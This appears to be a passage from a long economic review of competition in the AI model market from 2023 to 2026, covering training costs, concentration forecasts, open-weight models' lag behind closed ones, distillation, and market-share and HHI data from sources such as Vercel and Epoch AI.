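Whether rivals survive depends on the price. If a query sells for three cents and costs one cent to serve, it leaves two cents towards training. At that price, 100 billion queries would pay for two $1 billion training runs, and a trillion would pay for twenty. In general, the market has room for Q(p − c)/F developers, where Q is the number of queries, p the price, c the serving cost and F the training cost.

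If the models are interchangeable, however, rivals will undercut one another until the price is close to one cent, and no developer will recover the cost of training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. To survive it, a developer needs a model that some customers will pay extra for, or investors who will cover its losses.

Room for rivals also shrinks if training costs rise faster than the market grows. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months, a rise of about 2.8-fold a year. A market with room for twenty developers would still have room for twenty after five years if the money available for training grew at the same rate, but for only three if that money doubled each year.

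### What training costs

OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, released in 2023, and outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about $1 billion. These figures usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

Forecasts of training costs depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by 2030. They cite growth of about 3.1-fold a year and a computing cost of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which together give about $350 billion for a model in 2030. If costs only double each year, the low end of a later Epoch AI estimate, the result is $17 billion. Korinek and Vipra expected growth to slow as training took up more of the economy.

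Goldstein and Salib argue that training is cheap relative to the market it gives a developer access to. They compare a $1 billion training run with perhaps $5 billion a year to serve ChatGPT's users and more than $10 billion in annual revenue. On those figures, the revenue left after serving would pay for at least five such runs, and a second developer training its own $1 billion model would raise the combined cost of training and serving by about 17%.

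But OpenAI was losing money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute largely to spending on research and growth. Much of that spending is also a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer that stopped its research would soon fall behind. Leaving it out overstates how many developers the market can support.

Developers need far more capital than a single training run requires. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion.

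### The price war and what could end it

GPT-4's clear lead in 2023 did not last. When Vipra and Korinek revised their paper in November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where users choose the better of two answers. The top model's score implied that it would beat the second-ranked developer's best model only 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

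Korinek and Vipra described the market as close to Bertrand competition. They still saw a strong tendency towards concentration, but left open whether one firm would win or many would survive. They compared the market to the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money for years because each hoped to become the monopolist. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and the few survivors could raise prices.

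Some smaller AI companies had already given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought rising training costs were an important factor in all three deals.

Network effects are weaker for AI models than for social media, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Users generate data that can improve a model, but *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the economist Joshua Gans that Korinek and Vipra cite, shows that this need not lead to dominance. If the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough, the lagging firm benefits more from it.

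Suppose each tenfold increase in data adds one point of quality. A leader with 100 million conversations is then one point ahead of a rival with 10 million. If both collect another 90 million, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 points. But if the leader attracts ten times as many new users, both collections grow at the same rate and the gap stays at one point. The size of the gap depends on how quickly returns diminish and on who gets the new customers.

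Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data almost irrelevant. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good problems for this training are scarcer than conversations with customers. This weakens Narechania's feedback loop for today's models, though they say user data could matter again for tasks that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's work.

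Korinek and Vipra described another feedback loop, which does not depend on customers. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. If progress does not become much harder along the way, its lead could grow until no rival can catch up. They presented this as a possibility and did not estimate its likelihood. A large market does less to prevent this than any other route to concentration described here, because the leader's advantage comes from its own progress.

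### Newcomers confined to applications

A market can be concentrated without being a natural monopoly. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted a concentrated market for AI models by asking what a company needs besides a good model. They drew on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that who profits from an innovation depends largely on how easily others can copy it and on who controls the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution networks and brands, that turn it into a product.

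Azoulay and colleagues doubted that patents or secrecy would keep skilled rivals out for long. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and engineers take what they know to new employers. But easy copying does not guarantee competition. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin because of their brands and distribution, more than two decades after the patents on its formulation expired.

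For AI, Azoulay and colleagues listed six such assets: computing facilities for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, influence over the benchmarks that rank models, private training data, and data from users. They expected large technology firms to control enough of these to keep newcomers out of the market for models. They also expected start-ups to build specialised services on the large firms' models, much as developers build smartphone apps on systems that Apple and Google control.

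This argument is stronger than the natural-monopoly argument if serving a model costs more than training it. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT may cost more every week than training GPT-4 did. At that rate, training would be about 2% of the first year's cost, so a second developer would waste little by training its own model. But it would still need enough chips to serve its customers, and Narechania and Sitaraman found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

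These forecasts are weakest in assuming that companies that own key assets, such as cloud computing capacity, will ration them. A cloud company with spare capacity earns money by renting it to a newcomer, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic while developing their own models. Azoulay and colleagues saw one possible way to avoid concentration, in which a "rogue" giant gives its models away to weaken the other giants. They had Meta in mind but doubted that it would stay open.

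### When a developer competes with its customers

Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers of a market, can benefit customers by removing a supplier's markup. It can also give the company a reason to mistreat other firms that depend on it. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, was also developing rival models and could use its position to strangle OpenAI.

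Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled a similar conflict one layer down. A developer sells access to its model and also runs its own application, perhaps a coding assistant. Other firms build competing assistants on the same model. The developer can give them slower or less reliable service without changing any price. Some of their users then move to the developer's assistant, but some rivals leave, and the developer loses their access fees. Giving its own application better service pays when:

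α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from users who switch, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The right side is the loss in fees, where p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality of the service the rival receives, and the elasticity η is the percentage by which entry falls when service gets 1% worse.

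Suppose the model provides half of an application's quality, the developer's assistant has 40% of the market, and each rival has 10%. Besanson's demand formula gives a margin of 1.67, and the left side is 0.23. If p × ρ is 0.16 and q is 0.8, the right side is 0.2 × η. Discrimination is profitable if η is below about 1.2, so rivals who can leave easily are largely protected.

Besanson assumes a single developer and identical rivals. He acknowledges that three major developers were selling to businesses in April 2026, and that software for routing queries between them weakens the incentive to discriminate. He also assumes each rival pays a flat fee, whereas developers usually charge by the token. With token pricing, a developer that gave rivals poor service would also lose revenue from those that stayed but used the model less. The single-developer and flat-fee assumptions make discrimination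 look more profitable than it probably is.

A developer could also reserve its best model for itself and chosen partners. Besanson's example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, so the restriction alone is not evidence that it was trying to exclude rivals. In a rough comparison of four companies, Besanson judged that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to discriminate.

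### Funding, switching and speed

Newcomers have already reached the frontier, which is the strongest evidence against the concentration forecasts. In 2017, Google had the transformer, the money and the computers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it with investors' help. Within 17 months of its founding, Elon Musk's company xAI had a model that ranked among those of the top three developers.

Outside funding can delay a shake-out without preventing it, though. Investors may be covering losses now because they expect a few survivors to earn large profits later, which is how Korinek and Vipra explained the large number of early online platforms.

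Easy switching is a more lasting protection. Customers can move between models or use several at once, and Goldstein and Salib noted that some may prefer one model's manner or its skill at coding even if another is better on average. But a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for two services, and Vipra and Korinek warned that businesses could find it hard to leave a model they had built their products around.

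Models also become outdated quickly. Besides the doubling cost of the largest runs, Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. Together these imply:

| Months after a $1 billion model | Cost of matching it | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 | $500 million | $2 billion |
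| 16 | $250 million | $4 billion |

A leader therefore cannot charge a high price for the same abilities for long, especially once open-weight rivals match them. But staying at the frontier becomes more expensive for everyone, and developers have less time to recover the cost of training each model. If a model costs $1 billion to train and serves 100 billion queries a year, training adds one cent to the cost of each query over one year, but two cents if a better model replaces it after six months.

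Goldstein and Salib describe a market with a few leaders and fast followers, which is close to what Vipra and Korinek forecast in 2023. They disagree mainly about how valuable it is to have the most capable model. Followers limit what the leaders can charge if most customers are satisfied with last year's models, but if the most valuable work always needs the newest model, a few developers could keep most of the profits while everyone else competes for the rest.

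### Forecasts and warnings

Several of these authors are often cited as predicting monopoly, but much of what they wrote was a warning about what a powerful firm could do.

| Author | Forecast | Warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania | Some applications may be natural monopolies, under stated conditions | Intrusive data collection and biased results |
| Vipra and Korinek | One or a few developers at the frontier, with intense competition behind | Below-cost pricing to deter rivals, and control spreading to other products |
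| Narechania and Sitaraman | One or a few models per class of application in some, perhaps many, fields | Developers favouring their own products |
| Korinek and Vipra | A strong tendency towards concentration | A shake-out, or one developer pulling away with the help of its own AI |
| Azoulay and colleagues | A highly concentrated model layer, with newcomers confined to applications | Less innovation in applications |
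| Besanson | No forecast of the number of developers | Worse service for rivals that depend on a developer's model |
| Goldstein and Salib | Continued competition, with followers close behind the leaders | Chip or cloud companies capturing the gains |

None of the concentration forecasts gives a date or a market share, and customers could fare very differently in a market with only a few firms. A market split equally among four developers would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But if their models were similar, competition could still push prices down to the cost of serving a query. Market shares can show whether only a few firms remain, but judging their market power also requires comparing prices with costs.

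## Forecasts that open-weight models would spread, 2023 to 2026

Goldstein and Salib expected followers to stay close behind the leading AI developers. A bolder forecast was that followers would also give their models away, and nobody could charge much for a model.

That forecast became famous in May 2023, when an internal Google document leaked. In it, a Google engineer wrote "We have no moat" and argued that OpenAI had none either. Meta had released its LLaMA language model to researchers in February, and the weights soon spread across the internet. Within weeks, volunteers were adapting the model cheaply and running it on ordinary computers. The engineer thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, so the forecast depends on how far free models trail restricted ones in quality.

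Meta followed Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 128.1, within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released ten weeks earlier.

### What copying does to prices

Companies that host an open-weight model pay to run it but not to train it. Suppose, as before, that a query costs one cent to serve and sells for three, leaving two cents towards training. If an equally good open-weight model appears, hosts will undercut one another until the price is close to one cent. A closed developer can then charge only one cent plus whatever its remaining advantage is worth to customers. If that advantage is worth half a cent, 100 billion queries contribute $500 million towards training instead of $2 billion.

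The developer of the open-weight model does no better, because it has to compete with hosts that have no training costs to recover. The forecast therefore holds only if some companies keep paying for training and earn their money elsewhere. Some have a reason to, such as Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the hosting market in the last quarter of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes queries to hosts. Of 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. List prices for many models were close to the developer's own price. Competition would produce this pattern if developers already charged little more than the cost of serving, but so would hosts copying the official price. Choosing among hosts still cut the cost of one Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B,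 by 37.8% compared with buying from the developer.

The hosts also differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they handled errors. The same model is therefore a slightly different product on each host, so some hosts can charge more than others.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

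DeepSeek put the computing cost of its base model at $5.6 million and of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000. An outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, which leave out earlier research and trial runs.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, and Moonshot scheduled its weights for release at the end of the month. Until then, Moonshot was the only supplier, so K3 was in effect a closed model.

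In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared the two launches and found no clear cost advantage for K3. K3's output price of $15 per million tokens was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about 130 million output tokens on the index's tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two slightly weaker models, Grok 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, cost $640 and $712. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

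Share prices fell after both launches, but different companies lost most.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), developer of GLM-5.2 | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that investors took R1 as evidence that AI would need fewer chips, and K3 as evidence that there was one more good supplier at existing prices. On that reading, K3 mainly threatened companies like Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and little else, whereas Alibaba has a cloud business and many other products. The comparison cannot establish this, because both periods fell in an earnings season and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

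K3 also shows a limit on copying. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone may download such a model, but few have the hardware to run it. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its capacity.

### Distillation and its limits

Followers can save on research by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, the skills on which K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

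Taboga gives two reasons to think distillation works less well than it sounds. One concerns long tasks. Suppose a student model has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step. The chance that it departs at least once in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a student model has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher's examples at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it departs at least once is about 10% over ten steps and 87% over 200. After a departure, the student is in a situation the teacher never demonstrated, so the copied examples don't show it how to recover. A follower can reduce the problem by adding its own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1.

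Developers can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy, and show customers only a summary. It is unclear how much a follower can still gain from distillation. But if Taboga is right, distilled models should look closest to the frontier on short tests and fall further behind on long ones.

### Commodity models or two tiers

Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that models had already become interchangeable. He compared their developers to the railway companies, which built the lines that steel producers and grain traders grew rich by using. He expected profits to go to firms with private data, experience of running AI in demanding settings, and customers' trust.

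Grogan assumed that open-weight models match closed ones on most tasks, that training costs don't keep competitors out, and that customers can switch models in an afternoon. His main evidence on training costs was R1, which he put at under $6 million, against a forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier models by 2025 or 2026. That compares the cost of one company's final training run with another's projected spending. He also pointed out that OpenAI used less computing power for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI put more into the later stages, so the example shows that spending shifted but is weaker evidence that the total fell.

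Customers sometimes switch entirely to open-weight models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Many others have stayed with closed models. On one routing service, use of the four largest American developers' closed models grew nearly 40-fold in the 18 months after R1's release, even as their share of total use shrank.

Taboga expected open-weight models to move profits around the industry without eliminating them, for a reason close to Azoulay and colleagues' argument about complementary assets. Most customers buy a working service, with software tools, search, enough chips and a company to hold liable, and a file of weights supplies none of these. His precedent is free software, which spread in the 1990s alongside paid software. Free web servers helped to build the commercial internet, which then needed paid databases.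 Still, firms whose main product had a free substitute could lose heavily. Volunteers also wrote much of that software, whereas companies pay to develop open-weight models and can stop.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, forecast that the market would split into a premium tier for customers who need the most capable or reliable models and a mass tier selling good-enough models at close to the cost of running them.

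The split follows from his assumptions about training. He put the cost of a frontier training run at $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumed that its computing needs would grow 2.5-fold a year while the price of computing fell 25% a year. The cost would then grow 1.875-fold a year (2.5 × 0.75) and reach about $18 billion in 2030. If a memory shortage limited the price decline to 10% a year, the cost would reach $38 billion. Over the same period, he expected the cost of reproducing the previous frontier to fall to about $5 million, so the ratio between the two costs would rise from about 40 to several thousand.

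The $5 million is the weakest of these numbers. Under the Epoch AI trends that Goldstein and Salib cite, matching a 16-month-old model costs a sixteenth as much as a new frontier run, and that ratio stays constant. A sixteenth of $18 billion is more than $1 billion. Matsuoka's figure is much lower because his follower pays only to further train a strong open-weight model, which someone else has to fund and publish in every generation.

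Profits in the premium tier depend on whether its prices hold when mass-tier prices collapse. In May 2026 they were holding. Output from Anthropic's Opus models cost roughly $25 to $30 per million tokens, and output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost less than 20 cents. Matsuoka gave five scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Companies with older, paid-off chips set mass-market prices |
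| Commoditisation crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly or premium prices fall with mass prices, and recent buyers of chips lose heavily |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Use grows at least 2.5-fold a year, and closed models keep their premium |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Weights become a commodity, and profits move to the software around them |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Export controls on models divide the world between closed Western and open Chinese ones |

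The crash scenario depends on how fast token use grows. Planned computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold by 2029, and Matsuoka assumed that the memory traffic needed per token falls 30% a year. If token use doubles every year, demand for capacity grows by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times a year, or 2.7-fold in three years, just enough to fill the new data centres. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year, demand for capacity rises about 5% a year and more than half the capacity stands idle.

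The probabilities are Matsuoka's own judgements. Over five drafts, he changed the probability of a crash from 15% to 30% and then to 25%. His estimates are most useful for showing that cheap open-weight models could coincide with very different outcomes for the companies that make them.

### How far open-weight models trail

All these forecasts need an estimate of the capability lag between the best open-weight and closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, and in May 2026 it found a lag of four months for the year so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months for hacking skills (October 2026).

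The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on general ability and found a lag of four to eight months. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task models can complete and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Task length has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so the best open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

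| Estimate | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | General | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

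Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models differ partly because researchers treat near-ties differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

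Open-weight models look further behind when the gap is measured in points. The gap averaged eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured lag also depends on the date of comparison. AISI compared each open-weight model with closed models on the day of its release, when the lag is shortest. Suppose the closed frontier advances steadily, and every three months someone releases an open-weight model that matches a four-month-old closed one. The lag is four months on each release day and grows to seven just before the next release, so a daily average like Epoch AI's would be 5.5 months.

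AISI's own results differed by length of task. It first gave the models 70 short exercises, each testing one skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI then simulated a company network of about 20 machines, in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. One would expect this pattern if followers learn partly by distillation, but it could have other causes. AISI also regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

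Epoch AI also found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. A likely reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Epoch's index relies on public results, so four months is probably too low.

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best, so the measured gap between open and closed models can understate the real one. If closed developers kept each new model in-house for three months, open models that trailed released models by four months would trail the best existing model by seven. Released models matter most for competition, because customers cannot buy the others. But unreleased models also matter for forecasting when a dangerous skill will become freely available.

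These figures give the age of the closed model that open-weight models have already matched, not how long they will take to match the newest one. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, but AISI warned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's jumps.

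Followers may win customers without closing the gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed comparably on AISI's short exercises. On those that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro. A customer whose work V4-Pro can do reliably has little reason to pay about 45 times as much for Opus 4.5.

### Concentration among open-weight models

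Anyone can publish an open-weight model, but downloads are concentrated in a small share of them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models. The 2,875 models that ever reached the weekly top 200, 0.3% of the total, accounted for half of all downloads.

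Concentration among developers fell and then began to rise. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then collapsed, and the share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, largely because hobbyists were adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models gained users. Together they had 14% of downloads of models less than a year old.

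The market was still scattered in the year to August 2025. The four most downloaded publishers had 36% of downloads, and the top ten's shares imply an HHI of roughly 460 to 570, well below the US threshold for moderate concentration. But the largest publisher, with 16.4%, was LM Studio's community page, which mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Three such repackagers together had more than 22%. Crediting each copy to its original developer would change the shares, just as music market shares change when record companies are credited with the music they distribute.

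Requests to hosts were far more concentrated in the AI Ping sample. Li and colleagues found that the top five model families received 87.4% of requests and that the HHI across families was 2,020. DeepSeek developed the two largest families, which together received 57.3% of requests, so the HHI by developer was at least 3,280, although 23 hosts offered the leading family. The sample covers only 16 families on one Chinese routing service, so it cannot represent the whole market.

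The two sources disagree partly because they cover different uses. People mostly download small models that run on their own machines, and the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. Hosts sell access to models hundreds of times larger, which few customers could run themselves. Few companies produced models of that size, though many distributed them.

### Developers that kept their best models closed

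Azoulay and colleagues doubted that Meta would stay open, and they were right about its newest flagship. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's service. It scored 155.1 on the index, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released 12 days later. The lag would have been shorter that spring if Meta had published the weights, so it depends on what companies choose to release as well as on what they can build.

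Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the same spring, is also closed. This was less of a reversal, because Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing the weights of other Qwen models. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before releasing the closed GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. Companies that give away one model and charge for a better one are creating the two tiers that Matsuoka forecast.

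Open-weight developers have also become more secretive about how they train their models. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with published training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

The strongest open-weight models in the 2026 tests, from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are all Chinese, so one government could greatly restrict the supply. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes official talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In a speech later in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and open source but also for security and control. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

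## What AI market-share data show in 2026

Nobody has a complete record of what AI customers buy. Each published market share covers only some customers and may count tokens, money, requests or paying firms. The figures therefore differ on how concentrated the market is, and even on which company leads it.

### The HHI since 2023

The longest series covers companies that sell access to language models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that their HHI, the sum of squared market shares, fell by more than half in three years, while the four largest companies' combined share (CR4) fell from about 95% to 81%.

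| Quarter | HHI | Du's label | Label under the 2023 US merger guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 4,558 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| First, 2024 | 3,215 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Third, 2024 | 2,650 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| First, 2025 | 2,290 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| First, 2026 | 2,086 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

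Du used the 2,500-point threshold that American agencies dropped in 2023. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated in every quarter of the series. In a market classified that way, if a company with a 34% share bought one with 2%, the HHI would rise by 136 points, enough for the agencies to presume harm.

Du put OpenAI's share at 65% in 2023 and 34% in 2026. OpenAI's contribution to the HHI, which is its share squared, therefore fell from 4,225 points to 1,156. That drop of 3,069 points is larger than the fall in the whole index because the combined contribution of all the other companies rose from about 330 points to 930. The decline in the HHI has also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 925 in the second and 204 in the third. Du concluded that the market was correcting itself and that antitrust action had become less urgent, but the slowdown and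 the current threshold both weaken that conclusion.

It is also unclear what the shares measure. Du had no transaction data and estimated the shares from proxies, without saying which ones. OpenAI's 34% could be closer to a share of tokens, of money or of customers, which can differ greatly.

### Tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. Each month it publishes the developers' shares of tokens and spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, when open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens but accounted for just under 4% of spending. Anthropic's models processed 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of spending.

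The gap has since changed quickly. The April figures come from Vercel's first report, *AI Gateway production index* (2026), and the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
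|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 26% | 61% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 30% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | – | – |

In October, heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of tokens for the first time. Part of the increase may reflect a change in how Vercel counted. Up to July, Vercel counted only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it left out open-weight models used through other hosts. If Vercel later included those, the share would have risen even if no customer had switched models.

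Closed models' share of tokens on the gateway fell from 71% in June to 64% in July, but their token volume still grew about 43% because total volume grew 59%.

The move to open-weight models, which are cheaper, also seems to explain most of the fall in the average price per token. In July the average open-weight token cost 24% of the gateway's average price, and the average closed token cost 143%. If those prices had stayed the same while the open-weight share rose from 36% to 56%, the average price would have fallen by about 24%. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a fall of 23.2% for August.

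Measured concentration depends just as much on whether shares are based on tokens or spending. In July, Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. Their squared shares add up to about 1,790, and the other developers could add at most 230, so the HHI for tokens was roughly 1,800 to 2,000. The HHI for spending was above 4,200 because Anthropic alone had 65.1% of spending. From April to July, the HHI for tokens fell from at least 2,390, while the HHI for spending rose. Du's latest estimates, an HHI of 2,086 and a CR4 of 81%, are much closer to the token figures than to the spending figures.

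Anthropic's share of spending is so large because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much, on average, as everyone else's in July. Customers paid that price mainly for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Vercel found that Anthropic received more than 80% of spending on tokens for coding agents (programs that write and test software largely on their own), while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of those tokens. DeepSeek's growth barely affected Anthropic's revenue from the gateway. The first open-weight models to take a noticeable share of spending were Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

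Vercel calculates spending by pricing every token at the developer's published rate, so its figures don't reflect discounts. If Anthropic's customers had paid 20% less than the published rate in July and other developers' customers had paid the full rate, Anthropic's share of spending would have been about 60% instead of 65%.

Cached tokens also complicate the measurement of spending shares. Agents send much of the same text to a model repeatedly, and developers charge far less for the repeated part. Suppose a customer sends 100 million tokens at $5 per million, and 80 million of them are repeats that cost a tenth as much. The bill is $140, but someone who ignored the discount would record $500. Databricks, which sells data software and runs a gateway for large companies, applies the discounted rate in its index. Whether an index applies the discount could move spending shares by several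 points, because developers differ in how much of their usage comes from agents.

### Why router customers are unusual

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. It publishes token counts, which makes it the most studied source on AI market shares. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected these counts for 2025. By their estimates, open-weight models rose from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December as a cheap closed model from xAI became popular. (Their introduction says that the share stayed below 30% all year, which does not fit the August figure.)

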